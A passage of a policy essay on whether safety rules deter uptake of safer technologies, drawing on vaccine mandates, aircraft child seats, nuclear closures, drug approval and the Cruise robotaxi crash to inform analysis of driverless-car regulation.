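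The table's first column of results gives effect sizes from *The barriers, facilitators and association of vaccine certificates on COVID-19 vaccine uptake* (Zhu, Serhan and colleagues, 2023). The second column comes from *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake*, which compared actual vaccination up to the end of 2021 with projected vaccination without certificates. All figures are percentage-point gains in the share of people with a first dose.

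| Country | Within 16 weeks of the announcement (90% interval) | By the end of 2021 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 12 (5 to 15.1) | 9.7 (5.4 to 12.3) |
| France | 8 (4.3 to 10.8) | 13.0 (9.7 to 14.9) |
| Canada | up to 5 (3.9 to 5.8) | not studied |
| Germany | 4.7 (4.1 to 5.1) | 6.2 (2.6 to 6.9) |

The two sets of estimates cover different periods and use different guesses about what would have happened without certificates, so they should not match exactly. Both show gains in every country. The second study also estimates that certificates prevented about 4,000 deaths in France, 1,300 in Italy and 1,100 in Germany.

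Mills and Rüttenauer (2022) compared each of six countries that introduced certificates with a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of countries chosen to resemble it from 19 that had not introduced them. In the 40 days after certificates came in, Israel gave about 247,000 extra doses per million people, France 72,000, Switzerland 47,000 and Italy 25,000. The Italian estimate is very uncertain, with an interval of about 1,000 to 74,000.

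Researchers found no significant effect on uptake in Germany, where many people were already vaccinated, or in Denmark, where vaccine supplies were short. The University of Oxford reports that uptake rose most among people under 30. Where the rule covered only nightclubs and large events, uptake rose most among people under 20.

Results were less favourable in some places. Zhu and colleagues reviewed 16 studies, of which 12 linked certificates to higher uptake or willingness, three found mixed or no effects, and one, in Russia, found a decrease. There, 27% of people surveyed said that QR-code certificates might make them reconsider getting vaccinated, and vaccination slowed in the two periods when the codes were introduced. Yet *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Incentives in Europe* associates Russia's certificates with a gain of up to 118,000 doses per million people per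 month.

The same European study found that compulsory vaccination had mixed results. Doses rose for a time in Italy after the government made vaccination compulsory for some groups, but they declined in Austria. Austria later withdrew its general mandate as the issue divided the country, according to *Determinants of COVID-19 vaccine fatigue*.

Distrust of the state may explain some of the failures. *Effectiveness of Mandatory and Incentive-Based Routine Childhood Immunization Programs in Europe* suggests it as a possible reason why vaccination fell at first when Serbia began to penalise parents who did not vaccinate their children. In Moldova, parents could evade a school vaccination requirement with forged certificates.

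### Refusing the next vaccine

A mandate could raise uptake of one vaccine but reduce uptake of others. Psychologists use the term *reactance* for the anger people feel when somebody takes away a choice and their urge to regain it. Someone who has to accept one vaccine might therefore refuse the next.

Betsch and Böhm (2016), in *Detrimental effects of introducing partial compulsory vaccination*, tested this with 297 people in an online game. Players made decisions about two imaginary vaccines, with rewards that depended on the outcome. The first vaccine was compulsory for 144 players and voluntary for the other 153, and the second was voluntary for everyone. Compulsion angered players who already had a fairly negative view of vaccination, and uptake of the second vaccine fell by 39%.

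*Vaccination policy reactance* (Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern in surveys and experiments with 4,629 people in Germany and the United States. Reactance to a COVID vaccine mandate reduced people's intention to get a flu vaccine and to follow other COVID precautions. These studies show that the reaction is real, but no participant risked losing a job or getting ill by refusing.

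Rains and Richards (2024) looked for the same effect in American vaccination records. They compared 19 states that imposed COVID vaccine mandates on groups such as state employees with 22 states that banned such mandates (CIDRAP, *COVID vaccine mandates may have had unintended consequences, researchers say*). First vaccinations did not change significantly between the two months before a mandate and the two months after, though the study had too little data to detect a small effect. In the mandate states, fewer people went on to get COVID boosters, and fewer adults and children got flu vaccines.

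The result about boosters and flu depends on one doubtful step. Rains and Richards compared states after adjusting for their COVID vaccination rates, which the mandates may have changed. Suppose a state with a mandate and a state without one have both vaccinated 70% of their people. If the mandate added five points, only 65% of people in the first state would have been vaccinated without it. People there were less keen on vaccines than people in the second state, so they would probably get fewer flu vaccines even if the mandate had no effect on flu vaccination.

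Fitzgerald, in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, takeup*, removed this adjustment, and all three results changed sign.

| Difference between mandate and ban states, in the model's units | With the adjustment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| COVID boosters | −0.072 | +0.045 |
| Adult flu vaccination | −0.119 | +0.058 |
| Child flu vaccination | −0.179 | +0.079 |

Rains and Richards replied with new models that accounted for each state's earlier attitudes and flu vaccination rates but kept the disputed adjustment. They again found lower uptake in the mandate states. When Fitzgerald (2024), in *Response to "Reply to Fitzgerald"*, removed the adjustment, the estimates changed sign again. This does not prove that mandates increased flu vaccination, because states that impose mandates differ in many ways from states that ban them. Fitzgerald warns against reading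 either set of results as cause and effect. For now, the evidence that mandates discourage people from getting other vaccines comes mainly from experiments.

Vaccine mandates in American cities had weaker effects than those in European countries. Pharmacy Times describes Elijah Neilson's 2025 study of nine cities that required proof of vaccination indoors, which found no consistent increase in first doses and no consistent fall in COVID cases or deaths. Neilson points out that many people were already vaccinated by then, and that those who weren't were often firmly opposed. City mandates are also easier to avoid than national ones because, as the Mercatus Center's *Indoor Vaccine Mandates in US Cities, Vaccination Behavior, and COVID-19 Outcomes* notes, people can usually travel to a neighbouring city without a mandate more easily than they can leave the country.

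### States that loosen school requirements

Every American state has long required certain vaccines for school, with exemptions that vary by state. Political resistance to these rules has grown since the pandemic. CIDRAP's *COVID fueled surge in state vaccine legislation, research suggests* describes a study in which nearly one in ten antivaccine bills that researchers tracked had become law.

Florida has gone further than most. In June 2026, its campaign to end school vaccine requirements appeared to have stalled (Sheridan, 2026, *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida*). Two months later, the state's health department proposed to stop requiring four vaccines, which protect against hepatitis B, chickenpox, pneumococcal disease and Hib, a bacterium that can cause meningitis. The state's surgeon general had approved the change, and the public had 21 days to comment (Sheridan,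 2026, *Florida seeks to repeal four vaccines from school entry requirements*).

If vaccination follows the pattern of seat belt use, it would fall soon after a mandate is repealed. Childhood vaccination may be less affected, because doctors recommend it at routine visits and most doses come years before school. Florida could be a good test, since the proposal would keep other vaccines mandatory, allowing a comparison. But it would also extend religious exemptions to moral and ethical beliefs and let parents keep their children's records out of the state database, according to CBS News' *Florida continues push to repeal four required vaccines for public, private schools*. The wider exemptions could reduce uptake of the vaccines that remain mandatory, which would make the comparison unreliable, and the missing records would make any fall harder to measure.

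### When officials question a vaccine's safety

Officials can also demand changes to a vaccine instead of requiring patients to take it. In July 1999, the US Public Health Service and the American Academy of Pediatrics called on manufacturers to remove thimerosal, a preservative that contains mercury, from childhood vaccines. They had no evidence that the preservative had harmed anyone and described the step as a precaution. Many babies received their first hepatitis B dose at birth, but the two organizations advised doctors to delay it until a version without thimerosal was ready, unless the mother carried or might carry the virus.

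The number of birth doses fell steeply. About one hospital in ten stopped giving the vaccine to any newborns, even those at high risk. A three-month-old baby in Michigan whose mother carried the virus died of hepatitis B. A vaccine without the preservative became available within a few months, but some hospitals were slow to resume the birth dose.

Much of this loss was deliberate, because officials had asked for a delay. The rest came largely from hospitals that applied the advice too widely. A survey of parents would have missed it, just as a survey of passengers would miss a robotaxi company's decision to withdraw.

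The second case is harder to interpret. On 13 April 2021, American regulators recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID vaccine after six women, out of about 6.8 million people who had received it, developed a rare and dangerous clotting disorder. They ended the pause ten days later and added a warning.

Vaccination in the United States peaked at more than three million doses a day at about the time of the pause, and then declined. Critics blamed the decline on the pause, which they said had frightened people. Others replied that vaccination would have slowed anyway, because the most eager people had already had their doses by mid-April. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine made up less than 5% of the doses given by then, so losing it could explain only a small part of the decline. For the pause to be the main cause, it must also have discouraged people from getting the other vaccines.

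National totals cannot show which explanation is right, because the totals would fall at the same time under either one. A better test would compare places that had relied heavily on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine with similar places that had not, though it would miss any alarm that spread equally everywhere. Defenders of the pause argued that visible caution preserves trust, which would reduce the long-term loss.

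### Why opposition did not always become refusal

Natalia, Delporte and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 passes and mandates on disease transmission*, reviewed 45 studies. Research on people's intentions gave mixed results, but research on their behavior found more consistently that certificates and mandates raised vaccine uptake. In one survey they cite, 42% of unvaccinated workers said they would not get the vaccine if their job required it, and 26% were unsure.

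Far fewer people refuse when a requirement is actually imposed. New York City dismissed 1,430 employees, less than 1% of its workforce, for not complying with its vaccine mandate. The comparison is imperfect because most city employees would have been vaccinated anyway and some obtained exemptions. Health care employers had also worried that staff would leave, but according to Tulane University, state mandates increased vaccination among health workers.

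The most likely reason is that refusing was hard. *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake* found that Germany's overall gain in uptake became significant only in late November 2021, when the certificate rule began to cover workplaces. City rules that people could avoid by eating in the next town had much less effect.

Many of the people whom certificates persuaded were young adults who felt little urgency, rather than opponents of the vaccine. Natalia and colleagues found that certificates did not persuade people with strong beliefs against it. The loudest objectors had mostly been unvaccinated before the rule, so their continued refusal did not reduce uptake.

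Neither explanation applies well to a government rule on crash settings. Somebody who keeps driving to avoid a utilitarian self-driving car does not lose a job or access to restaurants. The people the rule might deter are also would-be customers, so each refusal reduces adoption. The success of seat belt laws and COVID certificates is therefore a poor reason to expect that such a rule would reduce uptake only slightly.

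The interlock is a better guide, because it was a rule about how a car behaves and it left people free to buy an older one. It suggests that people who want the product will tamper with an unwelcome feature before they give up the product, and that their anger may have more effect on legislation than on sales. But drivers had to deal with the interlock every time they started the car, so it is closest to rules that passengers would notice on every trip, such as a low speed limit. Passengers might never notice a crash setting, so the nearer comparison there may be the Johnson & Johnson pause, when people heard in the news about a danger that very few of them would ever face.

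An analyst can use these records to adjust a survey estimate, but only in certain ways. If objectors can easily disable the feature, the analyst should lower both the uptake loss and the gain from the rule. If the rule would annoy people daily, the analyst should add a chance of repeal. If the only evidence of compliance comes from use mandates, the analyst should leave the survey estimate unchanged.

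## Finding out what people use instead

A rule that puts people off driverless cars increases deaths only if they switch to something more dangerous. In the imagined country, human drivers would cause 1,000 deaths a year if they drove every mile, and driverless cars would cause 500. Suppose a rule moves 2% of the country's miles away from driverless cars, which would have caused ten deaths over that distance. If average human drivers cover those miles instead, 20 people die, ten more than without the rule. If buses and trains with a tenth of the risk of human driving cover half the miles and human drivers cover the rest, 11 people die, one more than without the rule. If everybody affected stays at home instead, the rule prevents ten deaths.

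Sales and ridership figures seldom show what people used instead of the safer technology. Researchers have tried to find out for child seats on aircraft, standards for new cars, nuclear power and drug approval, though only some had good data and the rest had to guess.

### Child seats on aircraft

US airlines let children under two fly free on a parent's lap. In the early 2000s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) planned to require a child seat for each of them. The seats would protect some infants in a crash, but most families would have to buy another ticket, so some might drive instead. In *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003) calculated how many families could switch to driving before the rule did more harm than good.

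They first estimated the rule's benefit. Children under two boarded American flights about 6.5 million times a year. Between 1982 and 2001, 27.7 people died for every 100 million boardings, and 30% of the deaths happened in crashes with survivors, the only kind in which a child seat might help. The researchers assumed, partly from car crashes, that an infant in a child seat is half as likely to die in such a crash as the average passenger. They also assumed that a child on a lap is 2.5 times as likely to die as one in a child seat. On these figures, the rule would save about 0.4 children a year. Less likely assumptions gave estimates from 0.05 to 1.6.

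Each boarding that a family gave up would add about 300 miles of driving. Newman and colleagues set the risk per mile at 30% of the national average, because these drivers would mostly be about 30, sober and on fast rural roads. With their inputs, replacing a million boardings with driving would cause about two road deaths and avoid about 0.85 deaths in the air, since the whole family stays off the plane, for a net increase of about 1.15 deaths. Child seats would save only 0.062 lives per million infant boardings, so the rule would cause as many deaths as it prevents if about 5.4% of families switched to driving (0.062/1.15).

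The break-even rises to about 13% if the added drive is 200 miles instead of 300. It falls to about 1% if the parents drive no more safely than anyone else. Newman and colleagues thought the break-even was unlikely to exceed 15%.

They did not estimate how many families would switch. In 1995, the FAA used an economic model to suggest that about 20% would, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, thought this too high. The Cato Institute reports an earlier FAA estimate that a seat rule would reduce infant boardings by about 18%, but that figure includes families who would stay at home rather than switch.

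In August 2005, the FAA abandoned the proposal to require child safety seats on aircraft. Its administrator, Marion Blakey, said that if extra tickets forced some families to drive, "we're inadvertently putting too many families at risk" (Shackelford, *FAA decides not to mandate use of child safety seats on aircraft*, 2005). The NTSB had wanted a mandate for a decade and had classed the FAA's alternative, an education campaign, as an unacceptable response (National Transportation Safety Board, *Summary Board Action*). Miller's Associated Press report on the decision, *FAA*, contrasts nearly 43,000 road deaths in the previous year with 13 on commercial flights. Those totals exaggerate the difference in risk, because Americans travel many more miles by road than by air.

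The Federal Aviation Administration's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) gives a fuller calculation. If infants had to fly in child seats, an average party with an infant would pay 45% more. The agency assumed that a third of families would then drive on trips under 500 miles, with the share falling to 5% on trips of 1,000 to 1,499 miles. Overall, 14% of families would switch to driving, and 72 more people would die over ten years. The seats would save at most one infant in that time, since no child had died for lack of one since 1994.

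Nobody measured how many families would drive instead of flying. The FAA assumed one-third for short trips because 95% of travellers already drive that far, but that is weak evidence about the few who fly anyway. The conclusion hardly depends on this guess, though. If a 14% switch causes 72 deaths, a switch by one family in 500 would cause about one, enough to cancel out the single life saved. This break-even rate is far below the 2003 figure of 5.4%, partly because flying had become much safer and partly because the FAA assumed longer, riskier drives.

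### Old cars that stay on the road

When a rule makes a new product more expensive, people often use an older version instead. In 1982, the economist Howard Gruenspecht described how this works for cars. A stricter standard raises the price of new cars, so some buyers look for used ones, which raises the price of used cars too. Owners then have more reason to pay for expensive repairs, because the repaired car will be worth more. Fewer old cars are scrapped, so the cars on the road are older on average, and older cars pollute more.

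The effect is concentrated among cars near the end of their lives. In American data from 1999 to 2009, a 19-year-old car was worth about $2,000 on average, so one repair bill could lead its owner to scrap it. Owners scrapped about 14% of 19-year-old cars each year, compared with less than 2% of two-year-old cars.

Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, measured how strongly used-car prices affect owners' decisions to scrap their cars. They studied price changes caused by changes in petrol prices, because other causes, such as a rise in mechanics' wages, could also affect scrapping directly. More expensive petrol raises the value of fuel-efficient cars relative to inefficient ones without making either more expensive to repair. When a model's value rose by 10%, owners scrapped about 7% fewer cars of that model.

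Jacobsen and van Benthem then put the owners' response they had measured into a simulation of fuel-economy standards. In the simulation, 13% to 16% of the expected fuel savings disappeared through the used-car market. Part of the loss occurs because carmakers comply by selling fewer large-engined cars, which makes the used ones more valuable and keeps them running longer.

A loss of this size weakens a standard but leaves at least 84% of the savings. Exhaust rules can do worse at first, as the estimate for the 1981 standards showed. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Are vehicle air pollution standards effective, efficient, and equitable* makes the same point about appliances and homes, and suggests policies that retire old vehicles sooner.

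For driverless cars, what people use instead depends on why the rule deters them. If it adds several thousand pounds to the price, some buyers will keep a car they would have scrapped. If they can afford the car but dislike the ethical rules it follows, they may buy a new one that they drive themselves, with the latest automatic brakes. The insurance study that Waymo cites implies that drivers of the newest cars have an injury claim rate about four-fifths of the average. An analyst who used the average for both groups would overstate the harm from people who buy new cars and probably understate the harm from those who keep old ones.

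### Closing nuclear power stations

A government that closes its nuclear power stations imposes the strictest possible product mandate. The reactors' output is on record, so researchers know how much electricity was lost, but they still have to work out what replaced it.

Germany had 17 reactors when the Fukushima accident happened in Japan in March 2011, and it closed ten of them by the end of 2017. Over those years, output from coal stayed roughly level while wind and solar power grew fast. Without the closures, the new wind and solar power could have replaced coal, so these trends don't show that renewables, rather than coal, took the reactors' place.

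In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) trained an algorithm on hourly records of electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and power station output. They used it to predict how much each station would have generated with and without the nuclear closures. They estimated that the closures cut nuclear output by 53.2 terawatt-hours a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 of these, imports 10.2 and gas 8.3, and other fossil fuels replaced most of the rest.

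The researchers calculated how much pollution the extra fuel burned at each station produced, then used published estimates of the pollution's effect on health to estimate that it caused more than 1,100 deaths a year. They put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, mostly because of these deaths. They found that even the largest estimates of the savings on accidents and waste were far smaller.

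The death toll is less certain than the change in fuels. As a check, Jarvis and colleagues estimated the damage using air-quality monitors near the power stations and got about half their main figure, equivalent to some 540 deaths a year at the value they placed on a life. They reasonably preferred the higher figure, because the check covered fewer pollutants and only people living within 20 kilometres of a station. The version that Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha published in 2022 puts the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

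The main objection is that the closures may have sped up investment in renewables, so that part of what replaced nuclear power was clean. Germany did raise its renewables target for 2020 from 30% to 35% of electricity after deciding on the phase-out. To test this, the researchers assumed that renewable output would have been 30 terawatt-hours lower by 2017 without the closures, which they considered a very large response. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, reports that coal and imports remained the main replacements even after allowing for faster investment. A harder objection is that a few decades of operation can't reveal much about the frequency of a major accident that might happen once in a century, so estimates of the benefit of closing the reactors also depend on models.

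All of Japan's reactors had stopped within 14 months of the Fukushima accident. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, and by the end of 2014 household electricity cost up to 38% more in some regions. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) examines whether people died because they could no longer afford as much heating.

Neidell and colleagues studied 21 large Japanese cities from 2007 to 2014. They could compare cities because electricity prices rose at different times and by different amounts, largely because some regions had relied on nuclear power much more than others. A 10% rise in price reduced household electricity use by about 3%. Deaths increase in freezing weather, and they increased more when electricity was more expensive. The researchers estimated that higher prices led to 1,280 extra deaths in these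 cities between 2011 and 2014. If the rest of Japan responded in the same way, the national total was over 4,500.

These people lived in colder homes instead, so an analyst who looked only for the fuel that replaced nuclear power would have missed them. However, the Japanese estimate leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution, which account for most of the German cost.

The paper's most striking claim, that the higher prices killed more people than the accident, depends on the national figure, which is an extrapolation. One projection puts eventual deaths from radiation at 130, and another 1,232 people had died as a result of the evacuation by March 2015. Together these slightly exceed the 1,280 deaths in the cities studied. The comparison is also flawed, because closing the other reactors could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. The deaths from cold should be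 weighed against the reduced risk of another accident, which Neidell and colleagues did not estimate.

Both studies start from a real loss of nuclear output. In Japan, the researchers also measured the fall in electricity use, indirectly, from household spending. The death tolls in both countries are estimates from statistical models of what would have happened otherwise.

### Drug approval

A drug regulator can err by approving a drug that is useless or harmful, or by delaying or rejecting one that would have helped. A stricter standard of proof usually makes the first error less common and the second more common.

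Approving a bad drug is a more visible error than delaying a good one. Patients injured by a bad drug can often find out what hurt them, and reporters and legislators will ask who approved it. A patient who dies while a good drug awaits approval looks like any other victim of the disease. Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023) describes such people as lying in an "invisible graveyard" and argues that overlooking them biases decisions towards delay. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* asks how many people died yesterday waiting for a drug that will start saving lives tomorrow. These are good reasons to expect too much caution, but to show that a particular rule is too strict, somebody has to count the harm from both errors.

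The economist Sam Peltzman tried to do this in 1973. A 1962 US law required companies to prove that a new drug worked before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could approve it. Before then, according to the Cato Institute, the FDA could ask for evidence that a drug was safe but not that it was effective. Peltzman found that the average number of new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient not sold before) fell from 42 a year between 1951 and 1962 to 16 a year between 1963 and 1970.

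To judge how much of this fall the law had caused, Peltzman estimated how many drugs would have appeared without it. Developing a drug took about two years before 1962, so his model, as described in *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a critical account of the agency, predicted each year's new drugs from the size of the prescription market two years earlier. The model fitted the years before the law well and predicted 41 new drugs a year for the years after. Peltzman attributed the shortfall of about 25 a year to the law. According to Healthcare Economist, he estimated that the net cost to consumers, after allowing for the benefit of keeping ineffective drugs off the market, was about the same as a 5% to 10% tax on all prescriptions.

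Peltzman counted the new drugs that reached the market after the 1962 law, but he used a model to estimate how many more there would have been without it. The model had one main input, so it can't rule out other causes that slowed research after 1962, and these would make the law look worse than it was. A comparison with countries that kept their old rules would be a stronger test. His result is also in money, so it doesn't give a number of deaths.

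Defenders of the law reply that many of the missing drugs would have had little value. If 20 of the 25 would have been useless or no better than existing treatments, patients lost five worthwhile drugs a year and avoided the cost and side effects of the others. Peltzman considered this and concluded that losses from ineffective or unsafe drugs "appear to have been trivial compared to gains from innovation" (quoted in Mulligan 2022, *Peltzman Revisited*).

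That may have been true of the drugs sold before 1962, but it doesn't show what companies would have sold later without such a rule. Screening for harm also kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, off general sale in the United States. An FDA reviewer was not satisfied that it was safe. She was applying the older safety law, so the case supports checking drugs before sale more than it supports the 1962 requirement to prove that they work.

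How much a missing drug matters also depends on what patients take in its place. If a similar drug is already on sale, they lose little. Newborns whose hepatitis B dose was late in 1999 had no protection in its place. Mulligan notes that people may also turn to treatments outside the FDA's control, which may be neither safe nor effective. Requiring years of trials for a new drug may therefore leave patients using something nobody has tested. Mulligan argues that an analysis of drug regulation is incomplete unless it includes these treatments.

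### A checklist for the driverless ride

An average person driving an average car is a reasonable first guess at what would replace a driverless car, but it can be badly wrong for the particular rides a rule would remove. An analyst can improve on it as follows.

1. Start with the people the rule would deter. A rule that raises fares may lose passengers who would otherwise catch a bus, while a crash setting may put off those with a good car at home.
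2. Ask recent riders how they would have made their last trip if no driverless car had been available. A question about one real trip is easier to answer truthfully than one about travel in general.
3. Check the answers against what happens when a service stops or shrinks. California's freeway ban in November 2026 is an opportunity to do this, by comparing taxi bookings, rail journeys and traffic with those in a similar city that Waymo does not serve.
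4. Allow for trips not made. They cause no road deaths, but record separately what people lost by staying at home. A missed hospital appointment can be dangerous, as a cold house was in Japan.
5. Separate public transport from driving, and include the walk to the stop. Some short rides will become walks or cycle rides, which are riskier per mile than going by car.
6. Look at late-night rides on their own. Some passengers take a robotaxi because they have been drinking, and a few of them would otherwise drive. Include the people a drunk driver might hit.
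7. Adjust for the driver, the road and the age of the car. Newman and colleagues assumed that sober drivers have about 60% of the average risk, and that being about 30 years old reduces it by a further 30%.
8. Count everybody in the vehicle, and all the miles. A parent who refuses a ride takes the children along in the substitute, and ordinary taxis drive empty between fares too.
9. Find out whether the rule covers every operator. If it doesn't, riders may move to a driverless car with a worse safety record, much as users of a restricted AI model may move to a less regulated one.
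10. Mark each figure as measured, modelled or assumed.

The analyst then multiplies the share of rides going to each substitute by that substitute's risk and adds up the results. The table shows this calculation for 100 refused rides of equal length. All the shares and risks are invented except the 0.6 risk for sober drivers.

| What the passenger does instead | Rides | Risk of death (average human driving = 1) | Rides × risk |
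|---|---|---|---|
| Drives sober | 45 | 0.6 | 27.0 |
| Takes an ordinary taxi | 25 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| Takes a bus or train | 15 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Does not travel | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Drives drunk | 3 | 10 | 30.0 |
| All | 100 | 0.71 | 71.0 |

With a safety gain of 80%, the same 100 rides in driverless cars would score 20, so refusing them raises the risk by 51. An analyst who assumed average human driving would have estimated an increase of 80, over 50% higher. Three drunk drives account for 42% of the risk from the substitutes. If only one of those three passengers drove drunk and the other two drove sober, the increase would fall to about 32. Late-night riders are therefore the first group to survey, even if they take only a small share of the rides.

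## Counting the uptake that a rule gains through trust

An estimate of how a rule affects the uptake of driverless cars should count the people who ride in them only because the rule exists, as well as those it deters. If the rule attracts more passengers than it deters, uptake rises, and the argument that it causes deaths by slowing adoption fails. This could happen often, because people can't judge the cars' safety for themselves and may stay away until somebody they trust has checked them.

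### Why oversight might attract passengers

A passenger can learn little about a car's safety from how smoothly it brakes. At the human crash rate that Waymo uses as its benchmark, a car has an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. Somebody who took two four-mile rides a day would need about 90 years to travel that far. Even in a car ten times as dangerous, that rider would go nine years on average before the first injury crash.

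People therefore rely on the news, which gives them a skewed sample. Shariff and colleagues noted in 2017 that every major news organisation covered the first death involving Tesla's Autopilot, in May 2016, and that none of the other 40,200 American road deaths that year got such coverage. They compared driverless cars to the CIA, whose failures become public while its successes stay secret. They also expected *algorithm aversion* to make matters worse. This is the tendency to lose faith in a computer program faster than in a person who makes similar mistakes.

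If the public blames driverless cars in general, each company bears only part of the cost of its own crashes. If a company provides a tenth of all driverless rides and one of its crashes frightens away a tenth of every company's passengers, nine-tenths of the lost rides belong to its competitors. The company therefore has too little reason to be careful, and its competitors cannot make it more careful.

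A regulator can force a careless company to improve. After a crash, it can also find out which company was at fault and take only that company's cars off the road. Journalists can do some of the investigating, but they cannot make a company hand over its records. If nobody can tell the public which cars are dangerous, the cautious response is to avoid them all.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman on a pedestrian crossing, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. According to Cruise, its software misread the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was. It dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 mph, and stopped again with her still underneath.

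By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Staff met city, state and federal officials that day and planned to show them a video of the whole event, but nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise says poor internet connections probably stopped officials in three meetings from seeing the full video clearly. But California's Department of Motor Vehicles (2023) said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency.

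Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, did not find enough evidence to establish that staff meant to mislead officials at the meetings. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors (GM), and that the firm's report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions.

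Cruise's written reports are more damaging. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise left the dragging out of the report it filed the day after the crash and did not correct the omission in another report ten days after the crash. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

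California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023) cites both the cars' performance and misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise then grounded its driverless cars everywhere, saying it wanted to "earn public trust" (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). Its chief executive resigned, and nine other people left in December.

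The fines did Cruise far less harm than losing its permits, which stopped the business. Besides the $500,000, Cruise had to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA, according to the radio station KSFO, and $112,500 to California's utilities commission, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Fortune (2023) reported that Cruise had lost nearly $6 billion since the end of 2019, so the three fines together equalled about half a day's average losses.

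On 10 December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market, and did not mention the crash. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* calls the business "costly and full of reputational pitfalls". The crash probably contributed, since Cruise lost more than a year while its main competitor expanded, but GM might have stopped because of the losses anyway.

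### Whether the damage spread to Waymo

Some people did turn against the whole industry. On the day the DMV suspended Cruise, San Francisco's city attorney again called on the utilities commission to reverse its unlimited expansion of driverless cars, which would have hurt Waymo too (*City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). Less than three years later, the commission let Waymo expand to 18 counties.

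Passengers also kept using Waymo. Its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 150,000 by October, according to OODA Loop's *Alphabet’s Waymo Logging 150,000 Robotaxi Rides And 1 Million Miles A Week*. Growth continued after Cruise's exit, and Waymo (2026) reports providing 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024.

This rules out a collapse in demand across the industry, but a smaller loss could be missing from the figures. If 100 people want a ride and Waymo has cars for only 50, a scandal that puts off 30 of them leaves ridership unchanged. Waymo may also have gained some of Cruise's passengers. To detect such a loss, an analyst would need to know how many people tried to book, or how long they waited, before and after the crash.

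The case gives some support to the idea that regulators can contain a scandal. California issued permits to each company separately, so it could suspend one company while Waymo kept operating. But nobody can observe what would have happened without permits, and Waymo might have done just as well because the public could tell the two companies apart without help.

The Cruise case also does not show that every rule builds trust. California's permit system did not prevent the crash, and much of the anger was about what Cruise had left out of its account. That is a reason to value rules on reporting, but it gives little evidence about whether passengers would find a rule on crash settings reassuring.

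### How safe people want the cars to be

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked Americans how safe a driverless taxi would have to be before they would ride in it. In the first of three studies, with 1,745 people, only 11% would accept a car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver.

One reason is that people overrate their own driving. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. People who thought they were safer drivers demanded safer cars. That is sensible if they are right about their driving, but most of them cannot be. Respondents also demanded more of a driverless car than of a human taxi driver.

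The third study tested whether correcting the first mistake would help. The researchers told about half of 1,925 participants that most people think they are better than average. Those participants rated their own driving lower, at about the 61st percentile of drivers instead of the 73rd. They also became less demanding of human taxi drivers, but their demands of driverless cars did not change significantly. On average, participants wanted a driverless car to be safer than 79% of drivers, compared with 68% for a human driver.

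These numbers are rough. The second study illustrated safety with a passenger's lifetime risk of death but asked people to answer with a percentile of drivers, and a driver at the 79th percentile does not necessarily have 79% fewer crashes. The third study took place in May 2018, two months after the Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, when people may have been unusually worried. The researchers caution that real customers could behave quite differently.

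If the answers are even roughly right, a performance threshold reduces uptake less than it appears to. Barring cars that are only 10% safer than human drivers would lose the 11% who would have ridden in them, but the other 89% would have stayed away anyway. Some of that 11% may be people who know they drive badly, and they would gain the most from switching. A stricter threshold would reduce uptake more. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would satisfy someone who wants at least 75%, but a rule requiring 90% would prevent that person from riding.

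The studies varied who was driving but did not specify who had checked the car, so they cannot show whether an inspection would persuade someone who wants a 90% reduction to accept 75%. However, the failed correction in the third study suggests that information alone may not be enough.

### Polls and recent incidents

Older polls show how quickly fear can change. The American Automobile Association found in early 2017 that 78% of Americans were afraid to ride in a driverless car. The share fell to 63% that October, then rose to 73% in April 2018, after the Uber death and a fatal crash involving a Tesla. In a 2017 Pew Research Center poll, 42% of people reluctant to ride gave lack of trust as a reason and 30% gave safety, while only 9% gave enjoyment of driving. Oversight could address the first two reasons. But few of the people polled had had the chance to take a robotaxi, so the polls are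 a poor guide to what passengers do now.

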